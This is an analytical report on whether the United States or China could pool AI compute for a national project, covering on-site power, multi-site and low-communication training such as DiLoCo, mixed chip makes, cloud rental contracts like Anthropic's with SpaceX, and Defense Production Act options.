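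Colossus 2 is a strong counterexample to Phillips-Robins and colleagues' doubt that on-site gas can easily power gigawatt-scale campuses. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that the site had about 1.3 GW of gas and battery capacity, while only the older Colossus 1 had grid power. Colossus 2's builders began clearing land in February 2025, had 278,000 H100e running by October, and reached a million within 16 months of starting. However, they started with an existing building, and other developers can't all copy the approach while turbines are scarce.

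Larger projects usually take longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning and use, because the developer moves from renting chips to building data centers and then power plants. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, but one to two years was more typical for a project of that size. Longer lead times haven't slowed the growth of the largest site so far, but a pause in that growth until late 2027 would be an early sign that they are starting to.

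### Clearing the queue by government order

A state that wanted one very large campus could try to move it to the front of these queues. Berg and Ho (2025) argue in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the US government could do so under the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to fill its orders first. They estimate that a national project would need 7.4 GW, about six times Colossus 2's present IT power. Developers already planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, so the government could redirect most of it to one site. It could also take power from existing plants near a campus such as Abilene, which would use only about 2 percent of Texas's generating capacity.

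The argument has some historical support. The government used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had a top priority rating that put its needs ahead of other buyers'. Berg and Ho estimate that the new power would cost about $8 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $36 billion by June, so a national project could afford a large premium for speed. Many of the planned turbines were meant for other data centers, but those data centers would need less power if the project also took over their chips.

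A priority order can determine who gets a turbine more easily than it can increase the supply of turbines. It can skip a study or overrule a county, but workers still have to build the transformers, lay the lines and install the cooling. Berg and Ho think the government could speed up power construction less than most other parts of the work, and historically a plant of over 3 GW has taken about five years to build. Taking power from existing plants avoids that wait, but only where transmission lines can carry the power to the campus.

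Countries where the state has this kind of control haven't been much faster. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI, yet projects there take only about two months less than American ones. China can override local opposition, and Cottier's images show that builders demolished villages around Horinger. But the first building there took 20 months from land clearing to operation and held only 19,000 H100e. Chip shortages may explain some of that delay, and other Chinese projects are quicker. Everlyn and colleagues cite 100 MW in 12 months, and Alibaba says its modular design can support a large AI data center in about 100 days, according to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud plans to more than double global modular data center capacity* (2026). Private American companies have matched or beaten most of these times by spending heavily and generating their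 own power. A priority order might therefore save months at a well-funded American site and years at one waiting for a grid connection.

Even then, a pooled project would be too large for any existing campus. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 3.3 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should have less than 2.3 GW of IT power when it is finished in 2028. Putting the 2 million H100e inside China on one campus would take roughly 4 GW, because so much of that compute comes from H20s and Huawei chips. That is 18 times Bayin Ulanqab's current IT power and nearly six times what it should have in late 2027.

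## Whether separate sites and different chips can work as one

A pooled project would have to use several campuses at once, and probably several makes of chip. Whether these can work as one system depends on how much data the chips have to exchange, and how often.

### Why the chips in a training run exchange data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each batch of text, the chips calculate a gradient, which lists how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. They then update the parameters and repeat the process with the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times in one run.

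Large models don't fit on a single chip. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, calculates that training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, a model with 535 billion parameters needs more than 40 of Nvidia's B200 chips just to store it, and far more to train it in a reasonable time. Developers divide the work in three main ways, and usually combine them.

| Method | How it divides the work | What the chips exchange |
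|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Splits each large multiplication among several chips | Partial results, several times in every layer of the model |
| Pipeline parallelism | Gives each group of chips some of the layers | The output of one group's last layer, and gradients on the way back |
| Data parallelism | Gives each group a full copy of the model and part of the batch | The whole gradient, once per update |

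Tensor parallelism needs both high bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) and low latency (the delay before the data arrives). Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip racks can exchange 14.4 terabits per second with the rest of the rack but only 0.8 with the rest of the site. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* warns that a job can lose 43 percent of its performance if it uses the network between racks instead of the one inside them. Tensor parallelism between distant sites would be far too slow. A signal takes 5 microseconds to cross a kilometer of fiber, so a distance of 1,000 km adds 5 milliseconds to each exchange, and the chips would have to wait for several exchanges per layer.

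Engineers disagree about whether pipeline or data parallelism is better between sites. *CrossPipe* (2025) favors pipeline parallelism. Pipeline traffic grows more slowly than the computation as models get wider, so slow links delay large models less. But each site has to wait for the one before it, and a slow site holds up the rest. With data parallelism, each site can take a share of the batch that suits its speed, and the sites need to exchange data only once per update.

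### The traffic between two sites

Suppose two sites use data parallelism to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. If each number in the gradient takes 16 bits, each site must send the other

671 billion × 16 bits = 10.7 terabits

for every update. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that such a model takes 20 seconds of computation per update. To keep the exchange to 5 percent of that, or one second, the link must carry 10.7 terabits per second. If the sites could spread the exchange over the whole 20 seconds while they kept computing, 0.54 terabits per second would do. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 18 minutes.

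Dedicated fiber can handle this easily. One pair of fibers carries about 51 terabits per second, by the figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, so the faster link in the example would use a fifth of a pair's capacity.

Epoch AI also analyzed a far more demanding case, a 10 GW training run across 23 American sites on a 4,800 km fiber ring. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and neighboring sites would exchange 1.1 petabits (1,100 terabits) per update. At 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, each exchange would take 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds of latency. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, so the run would last at most 5 percent longer than on a single site. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of what the data centers would cost to build.

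By contrast, *GeoPipe* (2025) calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks between data centers impractical because of their cost. The disagreement is probably about who pays. At Epoch AI's price per kilometer, a 1,000 km trench costs about $53 million, which is about 4 percent of the cost of a 100 MW data center excluding chips, and a much smaller share for a gigawatt campus. Owners of a few large sites can afford that, but a trench to every small site in a pool would be poor value.

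Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for one. Long links between sites add points of failure, and a fiber route across several states needs many permits.

### What companies already do

Google has been training models across multiple sites the longest. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google's first Gemini model used more than one data center, though the number of centers and the distance between them are unclear. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings; Epoch AI guesses there were two to four. In 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart.

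Microsoft is building a network to link its large AI sites, including the Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, and says it is for distributed training across "geographically diverse" regions. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft had signed fiber deals worth over $10 billion, which he took as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centers. Lockwood lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example in notes on training across clusters.

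These companies connected sites that one owner or close partners controlled. A merger of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would put their chips under one management but wouldn't create fast network links between their campuses.

### Training with less communication

A project without fast lines can make its sites communicate less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

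1. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for H updates, called local steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
3. The sites average these differences: Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m), where M is the number of sites and θ_m is site m's parameters.
4. They treat Δ as a gradient and use it to update the shared model. This outer update has momentum, so it carries forward part of the previous rounds' changes. Every site then copies the result and begins again.

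With 100 local steps, the sites exchange data a hundredth as often. In simulations by Charles and colleagues, the 671-billion-parameter model needs a bandwidth of 687 gigabits per second under ordinary data parallelism to keep its chips computing 95 percent of the time. It needs 72 gigabits per second with 100 local steps and 28 with 300.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between rounds, so averaging them gives a slightly worse model, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from these experiments that a developer using eight copies would need 1.5 times as much compute to match the model trained with one. If the same curve holds, 40 sites would need about twice the compute, making them equivalent to about 20 sites without this loss.

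A newer version lets the sites work without waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), each site sends pieces of its model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. A site that breaks down misses some rounds and then catches up. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method across four American regions with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

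Two other groups used less uniform resources. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, and *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training on three supercomputers with different hardware. The table compares the results with ordinary training. Loss measures a model's error in predicting text, so lower is better.

| Work | Parameters | Copies or sites | Result |
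|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 copies | Loss 0.19% lower |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 copies | Loss 0.29% higher |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 copies | Loss 1.1% higher |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 5 billion | 8 copies | Average text score 69.8, against 70.1 |
| Douillard | 12 billion | 4 regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on such links |
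| *Covenant-72B* | 72 billion | Volunteers on the internet | "Broadly competitive" |
| *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* | Small | 3 supercomputers | Loss about 6% higher |

Under Charles and colleagues' scaling formula, the penalty for using four copies at 10 billion parameters is equivalent to losing only about 6 percent of the training compute, so Epoch AI's estimate may be too pessimistic for larger models. Charles and colleagues expect the penalty to keep shrinking as models grow, but for four copies it rose slightly, from 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters to 0.29 percent at 10 billion. This may be because they predicted the settings for the larger model instead of tuning them.

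The three-supercomputer run did much worse, although communication took only 6 percent of its time. It made 1,000 local steps between exchanges and used a small model, both of which tend to increase the penalty. It is still a warning that good results on one company's matched hardware may not carry over to an improvised pool.

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary runs. Epoch AI thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but it doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips this decade. A government or a merged company could have enough chips, so its main uncertainty would be whether the method works at that scale.

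At very large scale, separate copies may have an advantage. If each chip fails once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In simulations by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, a single synchronized run on that many chips does useful work 58 percent of the time, even if it can continue without broken chips. With eight separate copies, the figure is 88 percent. The assumed failure rate is deliberately high, but the gap is larger than most estimates of the penalty for using eight copies.

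### The claim about China's 40-city network

In December 2025 China opened the Future Network Test Facility, also called the China Environment for Network Innovation, with 55,000 km of optical lines across 40 cities. According to Gizmodo, its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that the network lets distant computing centers work together at 98 percent of a single center's efficiency. If that were true of all 40 cities, China could pool its scattered chips with almost no loss of efficiency.

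Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency* adds that one training iteration on a very large model takes about 16 seconds. If the 98 percent figure comes from the same test, the network added about a third of a second per iteration. That is plausible for a few centers with dedicated lines, and Epoch AI's design assumes a similar delay. But no public account seems to give the model, chips, training method or number of centers behind the 98 percent figure. The network reaches 40 cities, but they may not all have taken part in the test.

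The test that officials did describe was a file transfer. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou reached a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, which Tom's Hardware considers the network's most notable result. The average speed was

72 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 5,760 seconds = 100 gigabits per second.

That is fast for a telescope but slow for ordinary data parallelism. In Charles and colleagues' simulations, the 671-billion-parameter model needs 324 gigabits per second for its chips to spend even half their time computing. At 100 gigabits, sites could approach 98 percent only with something like DiLoCo and hundreds of local steps, which would also make the model slightly worse. The network may well carry far more than one transfer showed, but for now the 98 percent is an official's claim about an undescribed test.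 That is weak evidence that China can train one frontier model across 40 cities.

### Combining different makes of chip

An American pool would contain Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A Chinese pool would contain chips from Nvidia, Huawei and several smaller makers.

To move a training run from one make of chip to another, engineers must rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a particular chip. They must also replace the software that passes data between chips and divide the model differently. SemiAnalysis explains that each Trainium2 or TPU connects directly to its neighbors in a grid, while Nvidia's switches let any chip in a rack reach any other. Trainium2 also does fewer calculations for each byte it reads from memory, 226 compared with 300 to 560 for competing Nvidia and Google chips. A division of work that keeps one make of chip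 busy can therefore leave another idle. Engineers then must check that the new version gives the same results, because small differences in rounding can build up over a long run.

Even very large companies find it hard to use different kinds of chips. Meta uses Nvidia, AMD and its own chips to save money and avoid depending on one supplier, but its many years of engineering specifically for Nvidia chips have been an obstacle. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which has 58 authors, describes the redesign Meta needed to train efficiently on AMD chips.

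Running one tightly linked job on two makes of chip is harder still, because chips of different makes don't normally exchange data directly. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) first sent the data through the servers' ordinary processors, which works with both makes but is slow, and then built a faster route from chip to chip. A pool with five or six makes would need such a route for each pair used in the same job.

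It is easier to give each make of chip its own site and its own copy of the model. The sites then exchange only parameters, which any chip can read. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tried this with four copies on each of two generations of TPU. The slowest copies ran 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers deliberately added further speed differences. The chips did useful work 84 percent of the time when every copy had to wait for the others and 100 percent when none did, but removing the wait cut the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late copies brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

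Both generations of TPU share Google's software, and the model had only 2 billion parameters, so this doesn't show that Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips could train a frontier model together. Anthropic already runs its models on all three companies' chips, which suggests that a merged American project could write the software needed to use them together. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips suggests that China's position is worse.

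### Work that needs no fast link between sites

A small experiment can run on any cluster that holds the model. A copy of the model that serves customers, does automated research or writes artificial training data needs fast links among its own chips, often within one rack, but not to other sites. Mixed hardware also matters less for these jobs, since each can stay on one make of chip.

Reinforcement learning falls in between. A central group of chips updates the parameters, but remote sites can generate the model's attempts at tasks with a version two to five updates old instead of waiting for the latest one. Sending a 671-billion-parameter model to a remote site at 8 bits per parameter takes about nine minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

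In a run called INTELLECT-2, described by Epoch AI, the developer Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model on more than 800 computers connected over the internet. The computers that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model, so about 80 percent of the work could be done over slow links. Generating attempts also depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, which suits China's H20 chips.

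Some chips could join a large training run for part of the time. In another test by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, extra copies joined and left during training, as they might if chips served customers by day and were free at night. Using 16 copies instead of 4 for half of the computation cut training time by 38 percent.

### How much of a pool could serve one run

At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100e, and their largest known campuses, one each, held about 1.5 million, or a quarter. Google has tested training separate copies of a model with more than five sites, so a quarter seems a fair estimate of the share a merged American project could put into one run soon after connecting these campuses. One campus has mostly TPUs and another has Trainium, and without those two the share falls to about 13 percent. With new fiber and software for every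 make of chip, the project could add more campuses and perhaps reach half of the 6.1 million, though no one has trained a frontier model that way.

China's share is probably lower and much harder to estimate. Bayin Ulanqab, Horinger and Zhangbei together have about 236,000 H100e, or 7 percent of the roughly 3.2 million that may be in the country at the end of 2026. Other large sites surely exist, but many of the remaining chips are in small centers or, if smuggled, in unknown places. A reasonable guess is that one training run could use a tenth to a quarter of the domestic stock. At 30 percent utilization, a run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would then take between ten weeks and six months, or longer if many of the chips were Huawei's.

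The remaining chips in either country could still run experiments, generate data and attempts for reinforcement learning, and host AI researchers. Dean forecasts that a leading company in late 2027 will use only about 20 percent of its compute for training. If that is roughly right, an American pool could put most of its chips to good use even if three quarters of them never joined the main run. A Chinese pool at the low end of the range would have plenty of compute for research but too little in one run to train the largest models quickly.

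## Cloud rental and contracts as pooling by the market

American developers already pool chips from many owners without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they add, and one project directs the rented chips for the length of the contract.

### How a compute contract works

A developer and a cloud company agree on an amount of capacity, a delivery date and a term of several years. The cloud company usually borrows to buy the chips, and its lenders want to know that someone will pay for them. The contract therefore sets a minimum payment that the developer owes even if it doesn't use the chips.

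Anthropic had to describe its contracts to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the Microsoft contract runs from November 2026 to June 2033 and costs Anthropic at least $44.9 billion, or about $6.7 billion a year. The capacity arrives in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Otherwise it can leave only if Microsoft breaches the contract. The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum.

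Reserving capacity keeps other customers off those chips, but it doesn't tie the customer and supplier exclusively to each other. Anthropic rents from at least six suppliers. OpenAI long relied mainly on Microsoft but has since signed with Google and Amazon too.

Some cloud companies ask for payment in advance, but Anthropic's suppliers have offered it credit. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $15 billion from Amazon, $20 billion from Google and $42 billion from Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one such deal, in which a company set up for the purpose would borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect the main lenders if the used chips were worth less than expected.

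All of this depends on Anthropic's revenue, and its customers have committed to spend much less than it has. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that many of them can leave with little or no notice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

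### The main agreements at the end of 2026

The table lists Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts.

| Supplier | Commitment | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Must pay any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after an uncured breach by Amazon |
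| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach, or capacity not delivered |

Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute for 2028 to 2031. It has also agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for data centers that partners will build and manage for it alone, partly to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Its obligations total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that is due before the end of 2030, including some $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. Reports from September gave totals of only about $520 billion, partly because they left out leases.

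Anthropic's agreement with Amazon covers up to 5 GW, and its agreement with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 GW, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW in total at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's commitments are larger by some counts but less well documented. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put them at $750 billion in September. OpenAI forecast internally that its capacity would reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

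### How Anthropic came to rent a rival's data center

Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and the company had to limit how much its customers could use. On May 6 it announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, xAI's owner. The site had over 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 300,000 H100e, and Anthropic expected to be using them within the month.

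Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, explained that the company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a less flattering account from Bloomberg, in which SpaceX struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other sites. Both accounts may be true. Chips that were hard to add to SpaceX's main training run could still serve a tenant's customers if the tenant used the site separately.

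Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what it reportedly spent on all its compute in 2025, and Epoch AI suspects the price included a large premium. The deal also covered part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's June prospectus gave a total of about 325,000 chips across the two sites. If the extra 105,000 chips were GB200s like those in Colossus 2's first cluster, they added roughly 265,000 H100e and nearly doubled the compute in the deal.

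Either company could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice after the first three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing that SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told American regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. Musk also reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) points out that Musk would presumably decide whether it had.

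The two companies then enlarged the deal several times. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can give notice on the first agreement until January 2027, or on the second until March. At June's price per unit of compute, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 1.4 million H100e, close to four fifths of what SpaceX had at the two sites in November. Prices have probably risen, so the real number is probably lower. But SpaceX has also rented 280,000 H100e to Google, so its own laboratory may now have only a minority of the company's chips. SpaceX makes more than half its money from these rentals, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable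 than developing new AI.

The case shows that pooling can move a large amount of compute between competitors in weeks if the chips are already running and the owner can earn more by renting them out. Few other transfers would be this easy, because SpaceX had chips to spare and Anthropic had spent years building software that assigns work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Google and OpenAI have much less reason to give up chips that their own growing businesses need.

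A buyer that can get compute this quickly can also lose it quickly. One customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion in total on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so about half went to a competitor that will soon be able to end the deal with three months' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic could lose SpaceX's capacity before the long-term capacity meant to replace it is available.

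### Epoch AI's projection

If two laboratories keep renting compute faster than the world adds it, their share of the total must rise. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's triples. They therefore grow 33 percent faster than the world, and their combined share after t years is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

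| Years | Combined share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The share doubles after about two and a half years and passes 80 percent shortly before the end of the fifth year. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but the starting point is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

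Spending figures from November 2026 allow a rough test. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, while the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. Spending and compute can grow at different rates because prices change. Hardware has been getting about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, but the hourly rent for a given chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. The next table weights each laboratory by its compute at the end of 2025 and varies how much compute a dollar buys.

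| Compute per dollar over the year | Growth of the two laboratories' compute | Growth relative to the world | Time for their share to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 30% | 4.4 times | 1.70 | 1.3 years |
| Unchanged | 3.4 times | 1.31 | 2.6 years |
| Cost of compute rises 30% | 2.6 times | 1.01 | Decades |

The middle row nearly matches Epoch AI's assumption. It seems the best guess, because higher rental prices mostly affect new and short-term deals, while much of the two companies' compute comes from older contracts. But the range is very wide. If rental prices kept rising at the 2026 rate and the increases applied to everything the laboratories rent, tripling or quadrupling their spending would barely keep their share constant.

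### What could stop the share from rising

Money is the limit people in the industry argue about most. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) studied Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips*, Hoffman (2026) reports growing fear among the lenders who fund the construction.

Anthropic's finances support Hutcheson's view. At the end of September, the company had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, twice what it owes over the following year. It then sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising another $93.5 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Demand has also been strong. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion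 in the first eight months of 2026. One warning sign is that Anthropic's compute bill rose 77 percent between the second and third quarters while its revenue rose 47 percent, so its revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.07 to $1.72.

Hoffman's lenders have better reason to worry about the smaller cloud companies. In November, technology analyst Nick Patience noted that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which missed a deadline for a lease. Another contract, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that the supplier, Nscale, hasn't found. Bonds from CoreWeave, a larger company of the same kind, yield around 15 percent. If such suppliers fail to build, Anthropic and OpenAI will depend more on Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

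Chip supply limits the laboratories' growth more as their share of the world's compute rises. With a fifth of that compute, they can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger part of each year's output, but once they hold four fifths, they can hardly grow faster than total output does. Epoch AI estimates that to sustain fourfold growth at that stage, world spending on AI chips and data centers would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

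Competition from other buyers would limit how much compute a developer can rent sooner. Epoch AI cautions that long-term contracts already commit much existing and planned capacity to other customers, so OpenAI and Anthropic would often have to pay a tenant to leave. Meta has also signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The five leading American developers together used about 38 percent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If each developer's share grew 33 percent a year, the five would have all of the world's compute in under three and a half years, so some of them must slow down well before then.

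### Why the market stops short of a single project

Competition for chips takes compute away from weaker developers, but several strong ones remain so far, and suppliers have good reasons to keep it that way. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each own part of Anthropic, sell it compute, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its plans from what it rents. SpaceX spreads its risk in a similar way by renting compute to Anthropic, Google and the developer Reflection AI. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI pays $150 million a month.

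Even if Epoch AI's projection holds, the compute would be split between two American rivals. If they were equal in size, each would have about 20 percent of the world's compute in mid-2028, the top of the range that the AI Futures Project assumed for the largest American company. China would have only about half as much as either of them even if it pooled every chip at home, which together make up about 10 percent of the world's compute. The market forces that help Chinese companies rent chips abroad therefore also raise the amount of compute they would need to match an American project.

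### Chinese companies renting abroad

Chinese developers rent because American export rules stop them from buying the best chips. A company outside China can buy the chips legally, install them in a country such as Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100e includes ByteDance's cluster in Johor, projects by Tencent and Alibaba across Southeast Asia, and smaller amounts of compute in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing small cloud companies for access, but couldn't establish how many of those companies had agreed. None of the four major American cloud providers would tell ChinaTalk what share of their compute serves Chinese companies.

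In the spring of 2026 ChinaTalk described controls on remote access as "weak-to-nonexistent". Export rules had mainly covered where a chip goes, and a rented chip never enters China. ChinaTalk discussed two proposals to close this gap. A "know your customer" rule, which the Biden administration floated in January 2024, would require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export controls to chips that people use from another country. The Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access in November 2026, and the delays that followed at Z.AI and Moonshot AI suggest that this had an effect. It is still unclear how much of the million H100e China has lost, and customers that hide behind foreign subsidiaries may be hard to find.

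Compute rented overseas is the least dependable part of China's compute for a national project. Beijing can give orders to a data center in Inner Mongolia but not to one in Johor. It could tell ByteDance to turn over its rented machines to a national project, but the foreign owner might refuse the new user, and Washington could forbid the arrangement. China's own restrictions on sending Chinese users' data overseas are another obstacle. A reader of ChinaTalk's article suggests that they hinder training abroad more than distance does, though Beijing could waive them for a project it considered important.

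Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX is less risky than China's dependence on rented compute, even with a 90-day exit clause, because SpaceX would lose a very large customer by using the clause. The US government would lose no rent if it cut off Chinese tenants, and compute is so scarce that the owners could probably find new tenants, some of which might be American developers. If OpenAI had taken over all of China's rented compute at the end of 2025, a fully pooled Chinese project would have gone from 1.6 times OpenAI's compute to less than two thirds of it. The United States would have the strongest reason to cut off Chinese tenants just as China began to pool, so a Chinese planner should count only the chips in China.

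## Whether Washington could pool American compute

Most of the chips an American project would want are in the United States and belong to American companies, so Washington has far more power over them than Beijing has over machines in Johor. It wouldn't need all of them, since OpenAI alone probably has more compute than all of China by now. The United States is already ahead, so it would pool compute to extend or protect its lead.

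### Five ways to pool

The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) outlines the Act's three surviving parts. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. Title III lets the government use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand companies' production. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry, among other things. The table lists the routes to a pooled project from weakest to strongest.

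| Route | What the government does | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Approves an agreement among competitors | Title VII | Any company can refuse |
| Purchase | Rents or buys capacity | Ordinary contracts, Title III | Money from Congress |
| Priority orders | Moves its orders ahead of other customers' | Title I | Untested on this scale |
| Merger of laboratories | Permits or encourages developers to combine | Antitrust law or a new law | Owners must agree, unless Congress acts |
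| Seizure | Takes over data centers | A new law | Congress, courts and compensation |

Under a voluntary agreement made through the Defense Production Act, competitors can coordinate with the president's approval and have a defense against antitrust suits. During the COVID pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency made such agreements with medical suppliers to share information. President Trump invoked the Act for munitions in June 2026, finding that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires a finding in those words before the president consults companies about a voluntary agreement, so the government was probably preparing to let arms makers coordinate. AI developers could use the same provision to share research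 findings or a training run.

Buying capacity is legally simple but expensive. At the price in Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX, about $26,500 a year for each H100e, renting as much compute as China had at the end of 2025 would cost $74 billion a year. The Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its uses of the Act in fiscal 2027, more than half of it for chemicals, strategic materials and munitions. A large purchase would therefore need new money. It also couldn't easily start now, because the temporary budget, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), generally bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026.

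No part of the Act lets the president order two companies to merge. The government could decline to challenge a merger, or buy shares and press for one. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder. Title III does not mention buying shares. A House bill to revise the Act, H.R. 7688, would bar share purchases that gave the government 15 percent or more of a company.

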